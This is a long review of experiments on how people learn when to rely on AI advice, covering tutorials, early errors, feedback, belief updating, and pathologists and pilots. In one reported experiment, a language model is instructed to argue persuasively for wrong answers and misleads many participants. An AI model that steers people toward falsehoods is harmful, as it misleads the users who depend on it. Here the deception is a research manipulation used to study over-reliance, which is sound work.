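| | Images | AI right | Person right | Share on which people use the AI | Right before lesson | Right after lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
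| Highways at night | 200 | 180 | 140 | 20% | 148 | 180 |
| Busy junctions | 100 | 60 | 80 | 50% | 70 | 80 |

On highways at night, people get 148 images right (0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 140). If they always used the AI there, they would get 180, a gain of 32. Ignoring the AI at busy junctions would add another 10. Together, the two lessons would raise accuracy over all 1,000 images by 4.2 percentage points. This assumes that people's behaviour elsewhere stays the same and that, within each region, they are no more likely to use the AI when it is right than when it is wrong.

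If people already ignored the AI on 90% of the junction images, they would get 78 right, and the lesson would add only two correct answers. The software would probably teach something else, even though the AI gets 40% of those images wrong. A tutorial built only from a list of the AI's weaknesses would still cover junctions and leave out highways at night, where the AI is strong but people don't use it enough.

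A language model reads captions for 15 cases inside a region and five outside it, then writes a description of the region. The software finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and has the model write a new description. In one illustration, the first description covered highways at night in various kinds of weather but left out that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. A counterexample with heavy traffic helped the model add this detail.

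The regions may be less clear-cut than their descriptions suggest. When Mozannar and colleagues planted known regions in simulated data, the software recovered them poorly, scoring 0.02 for road images and 0.17 for exam questions on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. The software's regions were still somewhat useful, as a simulated user who followed ten of them made errors on 17.8% of traffic-light images, compared with about 19% for regions from three older methods.

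### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tried the lessons on two tasks. In the first, online participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road images. An image-recognition model showed them its answer, its confidence and a box around any light it had found. Data from 25 people produced ten regions. In each lesson, participants judged an image and got feedback, then read the region's description, the instruction, and how accurate people and the AI were there. They could also browse other images from the region. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

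The experiment had four groups of 50 people, who judged 20 images in each condition. The first group had no lessons and worked both alone and with the AI. The second took the lessons, then worked both with and without on-screen recommendations on when to use the AI. The third had simpler lessons, in which people practiced on examples from regions found by an older method and got feedback, but saw no descriptions of those regions. The fourth saw the recommendations but had no lessons.

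Everyone, including the people who got no lessons, first read a card about the AI. It listed the average accuracy of the AI (78%) and of people (72%), and the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image, such as 62% on those with one to four traffic lights. The experiment therefore measured what the lessons added to a short written briefing.

The second task used multiple-choice exam questions from 14 subjects, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5, a language model. Participants answered 15 questions in each condition, and those who took lessons studied seven regions.

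| Accuracy | Traffic-light images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations without lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| After practice and feedback only | 80.4% | not tested |

People who had taken the lessons were 5.4 points more accurate on the images than people who used the AI without the lessons, a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.042). The group with only practice and feedback gained 3.2 points, which was not significant. Mozannar and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity with the task does not explain the improvement.

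Comparing the two kinds of lesson directly gives a weaker result, a difference of 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.9, so the descriptions may have added nothing to practice with feedback. The full lessons were also only 1.2 points ahead of recommendations without lessons.

It is also unclear how the lessons helped. People who had taken them pressed "Use AI" on 25.5% of images, up from 16.5%. Since people and the AI were about equally accurate, handing over an extra 9% of images at random would have made almost no difference to accuracy. People may have learned which images to hand over, become better at spotting blurred traffic lights, or made better use of the AI's displayed answer without pressing the button. Accuracy and button presses are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Hit rates and correct rejection rates would have shown whether people had become better at telling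 right advice from wrong.

Adding recommendations after the lessons raised use of the button to 66.5%, and accuracy dropped to 79.9%, close to that of the AI alone. People who saw recommendations without lessons pressed the button on 21.4% of images. This difference is hard to explain, because both groups saw the same kind of recommendations.

The lessons did not help with the exam questions. People alone were 20 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, so there were probably few kinds of question on which they could do better by ignoring it. GPT-3.5 also sometimes wrote in its explanation that it could not answer the question, so people could see without training that its answer was unreliable. Even without lessons, people with the AI scored slightly higher than the AI alone, though the difference was not significant.

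Recommendations without lessons seemed to lower accuracy on this task by 5.2 points and add about six seconds per question. The drop in accuracy was not significant after the correction (*p* = 0.10), and on the images the same kind of recommendation went with a non-significant gain of 4.2 points. Together, the two tasks do not establish that recommendations without training make people perform worse.

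Newer models have replaced both AIs. A newer model would have different weak spots, so a designer would have to compute new regions. Someone trained on the old regions might ignore the new model in places where it had improved. Even the finding about exam questions may not carry over, because it depends on the gap between the model and its users. The method might still help with a newer model, but the 2023 results cannot show how much.

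### Correcting people's view of themselves

A tutorial can also teach people about their own accuracy. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tried this in *Knowing About Knowing* with 249 online participants, using difficult logic questions with four options each. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. They did six questions, then four that served as a tutorial for half the groups, then six more. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

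During the tutorial, people learned the correct answer to each question. Those who had chosen wrongly also read why it was right and why their own answer was wrong. The other groups did the same four questions without feedback. Some groups also saw highlighted phrases that had influenced the AI, but the highlights had no significant effect.

People who overrated themselves had relied less on the AI and done worse in the first set, so the tutorial was meant for them. Among the 87 people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14. Their reliance on the AI did not become significantly more appropriate overall, and average trust in it barely changed, from 3.00 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

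The overall result combined opposite changes in two groups. Among the 50 people who had overrated themselves, accuracy rose from 46% to 51%. They switched to correct advice more often and kept more of their own correct answers when the advice was wrong, but none of these changes met the study's strict threshold for significance. Among the 37 people who had underrated themselves, accuracy dropped from 73% to 55%. When the AI was wrong, they kept a correct first answer only 30% of the time, down from 72%.

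He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the second group overconfident, or that seeing the AI fail made them reluctant to use it. But the tutorial may not have caused the decline. People who underrate themselves on a six-question test have often just done well on it, partly by luck. For someone who is right 57% of the time, about the average in this study, luck alone typically moves a six-question score up or down by 20 percentage points. With or without a tutorial, people with lucky first scores would on average do worse on the next set, and those with unlucky ones would do better.

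The same problem affects the improvement in self-assessment, since that analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. The groups without the tutorial also included people who had misjudged themselves, and comparing them with the 87 would have separated the effect of teaching from luck. Without that comparison, it is uncertain whether the tutorial improved self-assessment or harmed people who underrated themselves. People with and without the tutorial did not differ significantly in accuracy or reliance on the last six questions.

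### Looking for the AI's mistakes

In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), the training concentrated on the AI's weaknesses. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. They saw the AI's advice, with words that had influenced it highlighted. Participants judged ten reviews, trained on eight more, and then judged another ten. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

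The training was a debugging exercise. Participants examined the highlights, corrected any that seemed misleading and said whether the AI's advice was right. They then learned the correct answer and which corrections they had missed. One group saw the AI's failures first, one saw its successes first, and one saw the reviews in random order. A control group judged the same eight reviews without the exercise or feedback.

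People's accuracy fell from 67% to 63% after the exercise. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They became no better at resisting bad advice, keeping a correct first answer 61% of the time, compared with 64% before. The decline in reliance was clearest in the group that saw the failures first, who switched to correct advice 29% of the time, down from 43%.

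The changes did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the controls, so some of the decline could come from fatigue in sessions that lasted 51 minutes on average. The exercise did not improve participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy either. They thought it had been right on about 5.8 of the first ten reviews, when the true figure was eight, and gave about the same estimate for the last ten.

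### Why an error can lower reliance everywhere

In both of these disappointing tutorials, the AI failed more often than it did in the main tasks. It was wrong on half of the hotel reviews in the exercise and a fifth of those in the main task. In the logic tutorial, it was wrong on two of four questions, compared with a third of the main ones. A participant who treated the training as a fair sample would have underestimated the AI's accuracy. Process-control trainers also include extra failures, but their operators could usually check a suspect diagnosis against the instruments.

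People can respond only to patterns they can recognise. In the hotel exercise, He and colleagues randomly chose which advice was right, and the feedback did not identify a kind of review that the AI handled poorly, so participants could learn that the AI sometimes failed but not when to expect it. Mozannar and colleagues' lessons at least tried to show where each piece of advice stopped applying.

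A vague lesson about when to distrust an AI can lower accuracy by more than a precise one would raise it. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones, and a fifth of cases are unusual. A person who would be right 65% of the time on either kind without the AI, but always follows it, gets 80% of cases right. If training teaches the person to override the AI only on unusual cases, accuracy rises to 85%. If it instead makes the person ignore the AI on a random half of all cases, accuracy falls to 72.5%. An evaluator who measured only over-reliance would see an improvement both times, because the person accepts wrong advice less often.

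People may also react more strongly to an AI's mistake than to a person's. In research by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm and a human forecaster make the same error lost confidence in the algorithm faster. The order of events could add to this, since an early failure shapes how people see what follows, but the differences between orders in the hotel experiment were too small to confirm it. Feedback can also make people more confident in themselves. Someone who gets a question right when the AI gets it wrong may conclude that they are the better judge in general.

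Machine-learning literacy tutorials, which teach people about the limits of models, have had better results. He et al. describe two studies by Chiang and Yin. In the 2021 study, a brief lesson explained that a model may perform worse on data unlike its training data, and people then relied on it less for such data. In the 2022 study, tutorials reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but did not change reliance among weaker performers. Perhaps a warning about the AI, like a low confidence score, is more useful to people who can solve the problem themselves.

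He and colleagues recommend that tutorials show the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the AI. A trainer who needs extra failures to make a point could also state how common failures are in normal use. The card in the traffic-light experiment similarly gave overall accuracy before the lessons began.

### Aids without a training phase

Designers can also change how the advice appears instead of training users. One approach is to make people think before they accept it. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, as described by He and colleagues, people had to ask for the AI's advice, answer before seeing it, or wait for it. These measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

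*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of changing a language model's advice in an experiment with 400 people. One added a disclaimer about relying on the model, another highlighted uncertain parts of its answer, and the third left people to work out the answer from the reasoning. Participants solved logic problems from a law-school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then after seeing the advice. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

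This resembles the debugging exercise more than the traffic-light lessons. A disclaimer that appears with every answer gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Highlighting uncertain passages could, but only if the highlights mark places where the model is wrong and people can do better. A tutorial takes time only once, though it can become outdated when the model changes. Changes to the advice, such as a waiting period or a harder-to-read answer, take time on every case, including the many where the AI is right.

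### What a count of studies can show

Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and found 22 among 729 search results. They coded the effect of the interventions as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six, which leaves at least four studies unaccounted for. The studies tested many kinds of intervention, so these figures don't show how often tutorials succeed.

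The count is a reason not to assume that an intervention will help just because its purpose is sensible. It may also be evidence that interventions do affect reliance. If none of them had any effect, and each study ran one test at the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 18 studies would report an effect by chance, but 12 did. This argument is weaker if the studies tested several measures, as researchers often do, because each extra test makes a chance result more likely.

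The balance between positive and negative results is much less informative. If each of the 12 effects were equally likely to go either way, seven or more would be positive about 39% of the time. The count also gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one. It ignores the size of the effects, so seven slight improvements could matter less than five serious declines. A study with no significant effect may also have had too few participants to detect a useful one.

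A count of results also hides the studies' limits. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and 20 had people answer before seeing the AI's advice, so they provide little evidence about experienced drone operators choosing between "Auto" and "Manual". Not every experiment fits a single category, either. Mozannar and colleagues' lessons would belong in two of the three because they raised accuracy on traffic-light images but not on exam questions.

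## Experiments on early errors and feedback

First-time chatbot users usually get no tutorial. They learn when to rely on the chatbot from their first few tasks, which nobody has chosen for that purpose. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people learn this way. An AI adviser gave participants right answers, wrong answers or a mixture in four conversations, and the researchers then measured how many of them it persuaded in a fifth conversation.

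### Four conversations and then a test

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky, and people got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser by text chat, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

The adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two, so people could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed.

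In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the last question was one they had felt unsure about. The adviser persuaded 95% of people if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would switch answers about 40% of the time by chance, so four confirmed errors in a row weakened the adviser's influence but did not remove it. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the correct answers, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

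In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so any student it persuaded was over-relying on it. The researchers randomly chose which students learned the correct answers. For some students, they also replaced the conversation with a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

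| Share who gave up a correct answer | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

The ten-point gap in the second row is not significant (*p* = 0.35), so people did not necessarily prefer the adviser that had misled them. The adviser's record made no detectable difference when nobody told them about it.

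Feedback led people to rely more on an adviser with a good record and less on one with a bad record. This protected people who had met a bad adviser, but made those who had met a good one easier to mislead the first time it was wrong. Feedback did not make people more careful overall. Averaged across the two records, 44% of people abandoned a correct answer on the adviser's advice when answers were revealed, compared with 43% when they were not.

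### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's reliance on language models starts high and falls only when they see evidence of error. Their fourth experiment supports this. It used a newer model, GPT-5, and gave feedback to all participants, who were adults recruited online. In the first conversation, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. This share was 90% after four correct answers, which was not a significant increase, but only 55% after two correct and two wrong answers. Other participants had a human adviser. A perfect record did not significantly help these advisers (51% against 45%), perhaps because many of them could not explain even a correct answer convincingly.

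The third experiment fits this conclusion less well. Among people whose adviser had always been right, 67% of those who had received feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. With about 50 people in each group, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although Jones and colleagues do not report a test of it. Feedback confirming that the adviser was right may have little effect when people are already inclined to accept the advice, but more when they would have to give up a firm answer of their own.

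People without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but only 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had resisted its false claims were no warier of it in the last conversation. Students without feedback in the second experiment also seemed to learn something about the adviser without acting on it. On a seven-point scale of how often the adviser was wrong, they rated the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, but they followed both about 90% of the time.

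A plausible explanation is that participants who disagreed with the adviser could not tell who was mistaken, because the researchers had chosen questions so that half of the participants' confident answers in the first four conversations were wrong. Participants could also reject one claim without judging the adviser as a whole.

People therefore learn little about an AI's reliability from their first tasks unless someone shows them the correct answers, as computed tutorials do in every lesson. For a pothole survey, that would mean starting new operators on roads that a crew has already inspected. The drone's automatic check is more like the one-line hint than the conversation, because it reports a result without arguing for it. Fewer people followed the hints than the advice given in conversation, but they needed feedback just as much to learn from the AI's record.

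The experiments probably exaggerate how persuasive an ordinary AI error is. The adviser had instructions to mislead, participants earned nothing for correct answers, and everything took place in one session. Real assistants also make more mistakes on some topics than on others, so a user who learns the correct answers might discover which topics to be careful with. Participants could not do that in five conversations with a fixed error rate.

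### When users can see the errors themselves

Some users know enough to spot an AI's errors without help. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared such users with novices by asking both groups to review an image classifier for insects, spiders and similar animals. The experienced participants had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, while the novices knew little or nothing about it.

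Participants all reviewed the same 40 photographs, each with a label and a coloured overlay of the regions that supposedly supported it. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half of the participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. The researchers did not tell them which labels were right. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

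Among the 111 people in the analysis, the order of the labels affected trust only in those with experience. Experienced people who saw the correct labels first began with fairly high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust and raised it only slightly, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Of these 27 people, eight said afterwards that their trust had increased a little, 11 said they had never trusted the system, and five said their trust had gone down. Novices trusted the classifier whichever labels they saw first, and overestimated its accuracy.

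Nourani and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but the interaction between expertise and order has a partial eta squared of about 0.20, calculated from their F statistics. This is a large effect by the usual conventions: the interaction explains about a fifth of the variation in average trust that the other effects don't explain.

Like Jones and colleagues' participants without feedback, the novices could not tell good advice from bad with any certainty. The entomologists had no feedback either, but they knew their subject and saw 21 errors in all. A designer who plans to let users learn from an AI's natural mistakes should first check that users can recognise those mistakes.

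This is limited evidence of lasting under-reliance, because participants rated their trust and their confidence in each label but never had to choose between the classifier's answer and their own. Low trust was also sensible, since the classifier was wrong more than half of the time. However, trust rose worryingly little during the long run of correct labels at the end.

### Recovering from a bad start

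Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, gave people more time to recover. Their 201 participants completed three sessions, two days apart. In each session they did two searches, each for the only one of 12 houses that met every requirement on a list, with a small bonus for finding it. They could look through the houses themselves or ask a system for a suggestion, which they could check against the list before submitting it.

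The system was either right on both searches in a session or wrong on both. That gives eight sequences of sessions, and 24 to 26 people experienced each. Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire after every session. The sequence had a large effect on trust overall (partial eta squared 0.47), and so did its interaction with session (0.49). These figures do not isolate the effect of order, because some sequences contained more right sessions than others.

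In the group that had one wrong session followed by two right ones, trust rose significantly after the second session and again after the third. Among the groups with two right sessions, average trust over the three sessions did not differ significantly by which session was wrong. But when only one session was right, average trust was higher if the right session came first than if it came last (*p* = 0.013).

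Tolmeijer and colleagues take this last result as evidence that first impressions matter, but it could arise without any special weight on the first session. If trust changes gradually, an early success also raises later ratings, and so raises the average over three sessions. Suppose trust starts at 4 and moves halfway towards 6 after a right session and halfway towards 2 after a wrong one. The sequence right, wrong, wrong gives ratings of 5, 3.5 and 2.75, which average 3.75. The sequence wrong, wrong, right gives 3, 2.5 and 4.25, which average 3.25, although the person finishes with more trust.

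The two studies reached different conclusions about whether people recover from early errors, but the number and timing of the errors differed greatly. The house hunters got two wrong suggestions and then four right ones, spread over days. The entomologists got 21 wrong labels in a row and then 19 right ones in about 20 minutes. In Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust after a single early failure, so 19 correct labels may not have been enough after 21 errors. The house hunters may also have thought the system was learning between sessions.

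The house-search results include behaviour as well as trust. The table below pools the reported rates for the third session by whether the system was right or wrong in the first. Both categories combine groups that saw the system be right in the second session with groups that saw it be wrong.

| Third session, after asking for a suggestion | First session right | First session wrong |
|---|---|---|
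| Right suggestions submitted | 55 of 65 (85%) | 43 of 65 (66%) |
| Wrong suggestions submitted | 8 of 66 (12%) | 4 of 48 (8%) |

Four days later, people who had started with wrong advice were much less likely to use correct advice and only slightly better at avoiding wrong advice. This comparison is only a rough guide, because Tolmeijer and colleagues did not test it and it leaves out everyone who did not ask for a suggestion. Still, it suggests that trust scores can recover while some under-reliance remains.

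### Errors on easy or hard tasks

A designer who includes errors in the first tasks also has to decide which tasks the AI should fail. Users can easily recognise an error on a simple task, but it could make the whole system look incompetent. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

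Participants then wrote instructions for new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw them. A successful drawing earned them 50 cents. The bidding rules gave people a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth, so the bids measured how much they relied on the tool when money was at stake.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. For someone who cares only about expected winnings, a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance of success and 21 cents implies 42%. When the success rate that people had watched fell from 90% to 50%, their apparent expectations fell by only 12 percentage points. Their bids also depended on how well they thought they could write the instructions, which may explain some of this caution.

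People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, against 25 cents for those who had seen errors on hard ones. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.16), and the experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a big effect. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams did expect AI to be slightly less useful to them, so a questionnaire and a behavioural measure again gave different results.

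Easy tasks are therefore a reasonable place for the first errors, since trainees are more likely to see what went wrong and do not seem to overreact. But the average bid does not show whether people learned which diagrams the tool got wrong. If a drone's image check fails mainly in fog, it should also fail in fog during practice. From an obvious mistake on a sunny road, the operator would learn that the check can fail, but would also learn to look for errors in the wrong conditions.

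### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

Many AI systems do several kinds of tasks, and users may judge a system's accuracy on one kind by its accuracy on another. In Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju's *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people did ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. They used the same simulated AI throughout, but its accuracy differed between the three tasks. In each trial, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right in future.

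People's estimates of the AI partly carried over from one kind of task to the next. If their estimate at the end of one kind was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. These estimates were also the main influence on whether people used the AI's answers.

Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in people's estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Their version treats a person's starting belief as if it came from *S* earlier trials. If that belief is *p*₀, then after *c* correct answers and *f* failures the new estimate should be

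*p* = (*S* *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

With *S* = 10 and a starting belief of 70%, one failure should lower the estimate to 7/11, or about 64%. People adjusted their estimates in the right direction but, on average, only about half as much as they should have, which would leave them at about 67% in this example.

When people revise their beliefs slowly, their starting belief matters more, and the previous task partly determines that belief. Suppose a new drone operator practises with the navigation software first and finishes with an estimate of 95% instead of 65%. If people carry beliefs between a drone's functions as they did between these tasks, the operator's first estimate for the image check will be 9 to 12 points higher, although good navigation isn't evidence that the AI can spot potholes. Practising only the function that the AI performs best would therefore prepare operators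 poorly for the others. The trainees in the process-control experiments kept their checking habits for different functions separate, but they had a distinct routine for each function. People who use one chatbot for everything have fewer reminders that its abilities vary.

### People whose estimates do not move

An average of half the ideal revision could mean that everyone revises by half, or that many people do not revise at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. When estimates did change, they moved by about 95% of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes. The 95% figure excludes the trials on which people did not revise, so it does not show that those who sometimes revised were nearly ideal learners.

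People may also have learned something even if their estimate did not change. Biswas and colleagues point out that they may have rounded their answers or not bothered to report a small change. Under the formula with *S* = 10, a person who believes that the AI is right 90% of the time should move to only 90.9% after another correct answer, so leaving the slider alone is hardly a mistake. After a failure, the same person should drop to 81.8%.

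People were more likely to change their estimates when the result was further from what they had expected. The trusting user whom Jones and colleagues describe therefore learns almost nothing from another correct answer but may learn from an error, while someone who already distrusts the AI learns more from seeing it succeed. Because the same first tasks could teach one user something and be redundant for another, a designer could ask people what they expect before choosing which tasks to show. Fukuchi and Yamada's selective cues apply a similar idea to single decisions.

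### The cost of each kind of start

Early errors can make people reject good advice long after the AI has improved, but an error-free start can leave them unprepared for the first mistake. Most users will get an error-free start by default, because a reliable AI will seldom fail in a handful of natural tasks. Such a start also led the pothole inspectors who began in good weather to keep pressing "Auto" in the storm.

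The first experiment by Jones and colleagues gives an idea of how the benefit of early errors (people accept fewer wrong answers) compares with the harm (they also accept fewer right ones), because the adviser's final answer was right for some people and wrong for others. The counts here follow from the percentages they report. After an error-free start, people accepted 15 of 16 right answers and 23 of 24 wrong ones. After a start with two errors in four conversations, they accepted 20 of 23 right answers and 15 of 21 wrong ones. The errors reduced acceptance of right answers by about 7 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 24.

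If there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the start with errors is better when the AI is right in fewer than about 78% of the cases where it disagrees with the user. Above that, the error-free start leads to more correct decisions, because the AI gives few wrong answers for the user to catch. The groups are too small to give a precise threshold, and a designer worried about one disastrous mistake would set it higher. But the calculation shows why neither kind of start can be best for every system.

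In the house search, by contrast, a bad first session reduced people's acceptance of right advice by about 19 points and of wrong advice by only 4. People could check each suggestion against a list, so they rejected about nine in ten wrong ones however the first session had gone, and being more suspicious helped little. Early errors seem most useful when people cannot easily check the AI's output, and in those cases someone has to tell them that an error has occurred.

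Showing correct answers first and errors later, all within the practice period, might avoid the worst effects of showing only one or the other early on. The experienced entomologists who saw correct labels first lowered their trust as errors appeared, whereas those who saw errors first barely raised theirs. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing new users examples of both correct and incorrect output at the beginning, but say this needs testing. None of these experiments followed such a mixed practice period with real decisions.

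Early errors can also start the loop of distrust and disuse that Lee and See describe. Among the house hunters whose system was always wrong, the share who asked for a suggestion fell from 54% on the first search to 29% on the last, which was a reasonable response. During practice, a trainer can break the loop by having trainees look at the AI's answer on every task, even when they have decided not to use it.

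## Evidence from professionals and systems in use

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers who would never use the system again. A pathologist who grades biopsies with an AI's help already knows the job and may use the same assistant for years. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer, to learn what they would want to know about such an assistant when they first started using one.

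### What pathologists asked for

The pathologists wanted to know how accurate the assistant was overall and how it did on cases that people find hard. They asked what information it used, for example whether that included the patient's history. They also wanted to know whose diagnoses it had been trained on, whether it tended towards mild or severe grades, and what its developers had optimised it for.

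The developers could not answer all of the pathologists' questions, as Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*. Pathologists asked how the model handled crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled which images showed it, so the team had no accuracy figure to give. The model also made mistakes that no pathologist would make, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. Different engineers knew about different oddities, and the team had to collect them before it could warn anyone. The developers later labelled the subtypes, mainly because the model had stopped improving and they wanted to find where it performed poorly.

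Accuracy figures alone did not help pathologists decide when to rely on the model, because they did not know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. The team compared the model's accuracy with the pathologists' and found that the model was especially useful for telling grade group 1, the mildest, from grade group 2. Pathologists tended to grade some of the mildest cancers too high, so the training materials advised those unsure between the two groups to consider the model's answer carefully if it was group 1.

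This advice covers only one direction of disagreement, which can make it more useful than a general accuracy figure. Suppose a pathologist and the AI disagree on 100 borderline biopsies, all of which belong to group 1 or group 2. In 60, the pathologist chooses group 2 and the AI chooses group 1, and the AI is right in 45. In the other 40, the choices are reversed, and the AI is right in 16 and the pathologist in 24. A pathologist who always follows the AI gets 61 right, while one who follows it only when it gives the lower grade gets 45 + 24 = 69.

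Twenty pathologists used the materials in a study of the assistant. They read a slide deck before starting and received a short summary each week for eight weeks. Despite these reminders, eight of the 17 who completed a survey at the end did not mention the advice about groups 1 and 2. One pathologist said it was hard to absorb the material without seeing the tools in use, which supports offering practice as well as slides.

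With the assistant, pathologists who mentioned the advice graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the others. Without the assistant, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference that was not significant. The first group gained about seven points from the assistant and the second about three. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and say that it cannot establish cause. Pathologists who had often found the advice useful would be more likely to remember it. Everyone received the materials, so the study cannot show how much the materials added to the benefit of the assistant. A trial could measure this by giving the advice to only half of the pathologists.

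Some pathologists said they would have trusted the assistant less without the materials. They were reassured to learn that its developers had checked it against specialists' diagnoses. That reassurance may have been justified, but it would have raised their trust on every case, whereas the advice about groups 1 and 2 showed them where to use the assistant.

### Pilots and the people who depend on them

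A pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to take over, whereas a pathologist can look at a slide again. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied trust in software that could fly a small two-seat plane from gate to gate while a safety pilot supervised from the cockpit or the ground. The case study draws on about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023.

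Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and flight data from the tests. They estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold of trust they had needed to leave it in control. In this model, a pilot intervenes when trust falls below that threshold. The threshold is comparable to the operator's own success rate in the pothole survey, but it also reflects risk and convenience.

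The threshold was low during taxiing, higher during takeoff and highest during landing. At takeoff the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the software. Trust grew slowly in cruising flight, where the software held its course more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride.

Some interventions had little to do with safety. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing, when they thought the risk was very low, because the software accelerated and braked too gently for them. A researcher who counted interventions could mistake this impatience for distrust. Another preference looks more like under-reliance. Measuring the plane's stability required rocking it at increasing frequencies, and pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew the software had finer control.

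The trust curves are partly circular because participants based their estimates on evidence such as when the pilot had disengaged the software and how tense the pilot had looked. Trust would therefore be expected to fall below the threshold when someone intervened. Several of the researchers also work for Ribbit, the company that develops the software. This case report can show that an experienced pilot may want different levels of assurance in different phases of flight, and it can suggest what to measure next. But with five people and no comparison group, it cannot show how common this is or whether training would change it.

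The online survey in *Exploring the Effects of Experience on Drone Piloting* (Niichel, 2019) reached few experienced pilots. Of 187 respondents, 71 had never flown a drone, 71 had flown one once or twice, 41 often flew for recreation and only four often flew professionally. Average trust in drones did not differ significantly by familiarity (*p* = 0.57), which accounted for about 1% of the variation in trust.

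The survey included only four professionals, so it provides almost no evidence about professionals in general. It also concerned drones without autonomous functions, so the ratings measured confidence in the equipment more than willingness to let software take over. Niichel also asked respondents to choose a drone for an imaginary search, in which they had no real drone to lose. Most (132 of 187) chose one with propeller guards over a faster one without them, and this choice was not significantly related to familiarity either.

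A larger survey of working pilots could show whether experience and trust are correlated, but not why. If experienced pilots reported more trust, they might have learned to trust their drones by flying them, or pilots who distrusted their drones might have quit before gaining much experience.

Certification does not fill this gap, because a knowledge exam can check whether a pilot knows the rules on visibility but not whether the pilot would notice that an image check had started to fail in fog. As of 2019, according to Niichel, American rules required certified pilots of small drones to be at least 16, understand English, be fit to fly, pass a knowledge exam and renew the certificate every two years.

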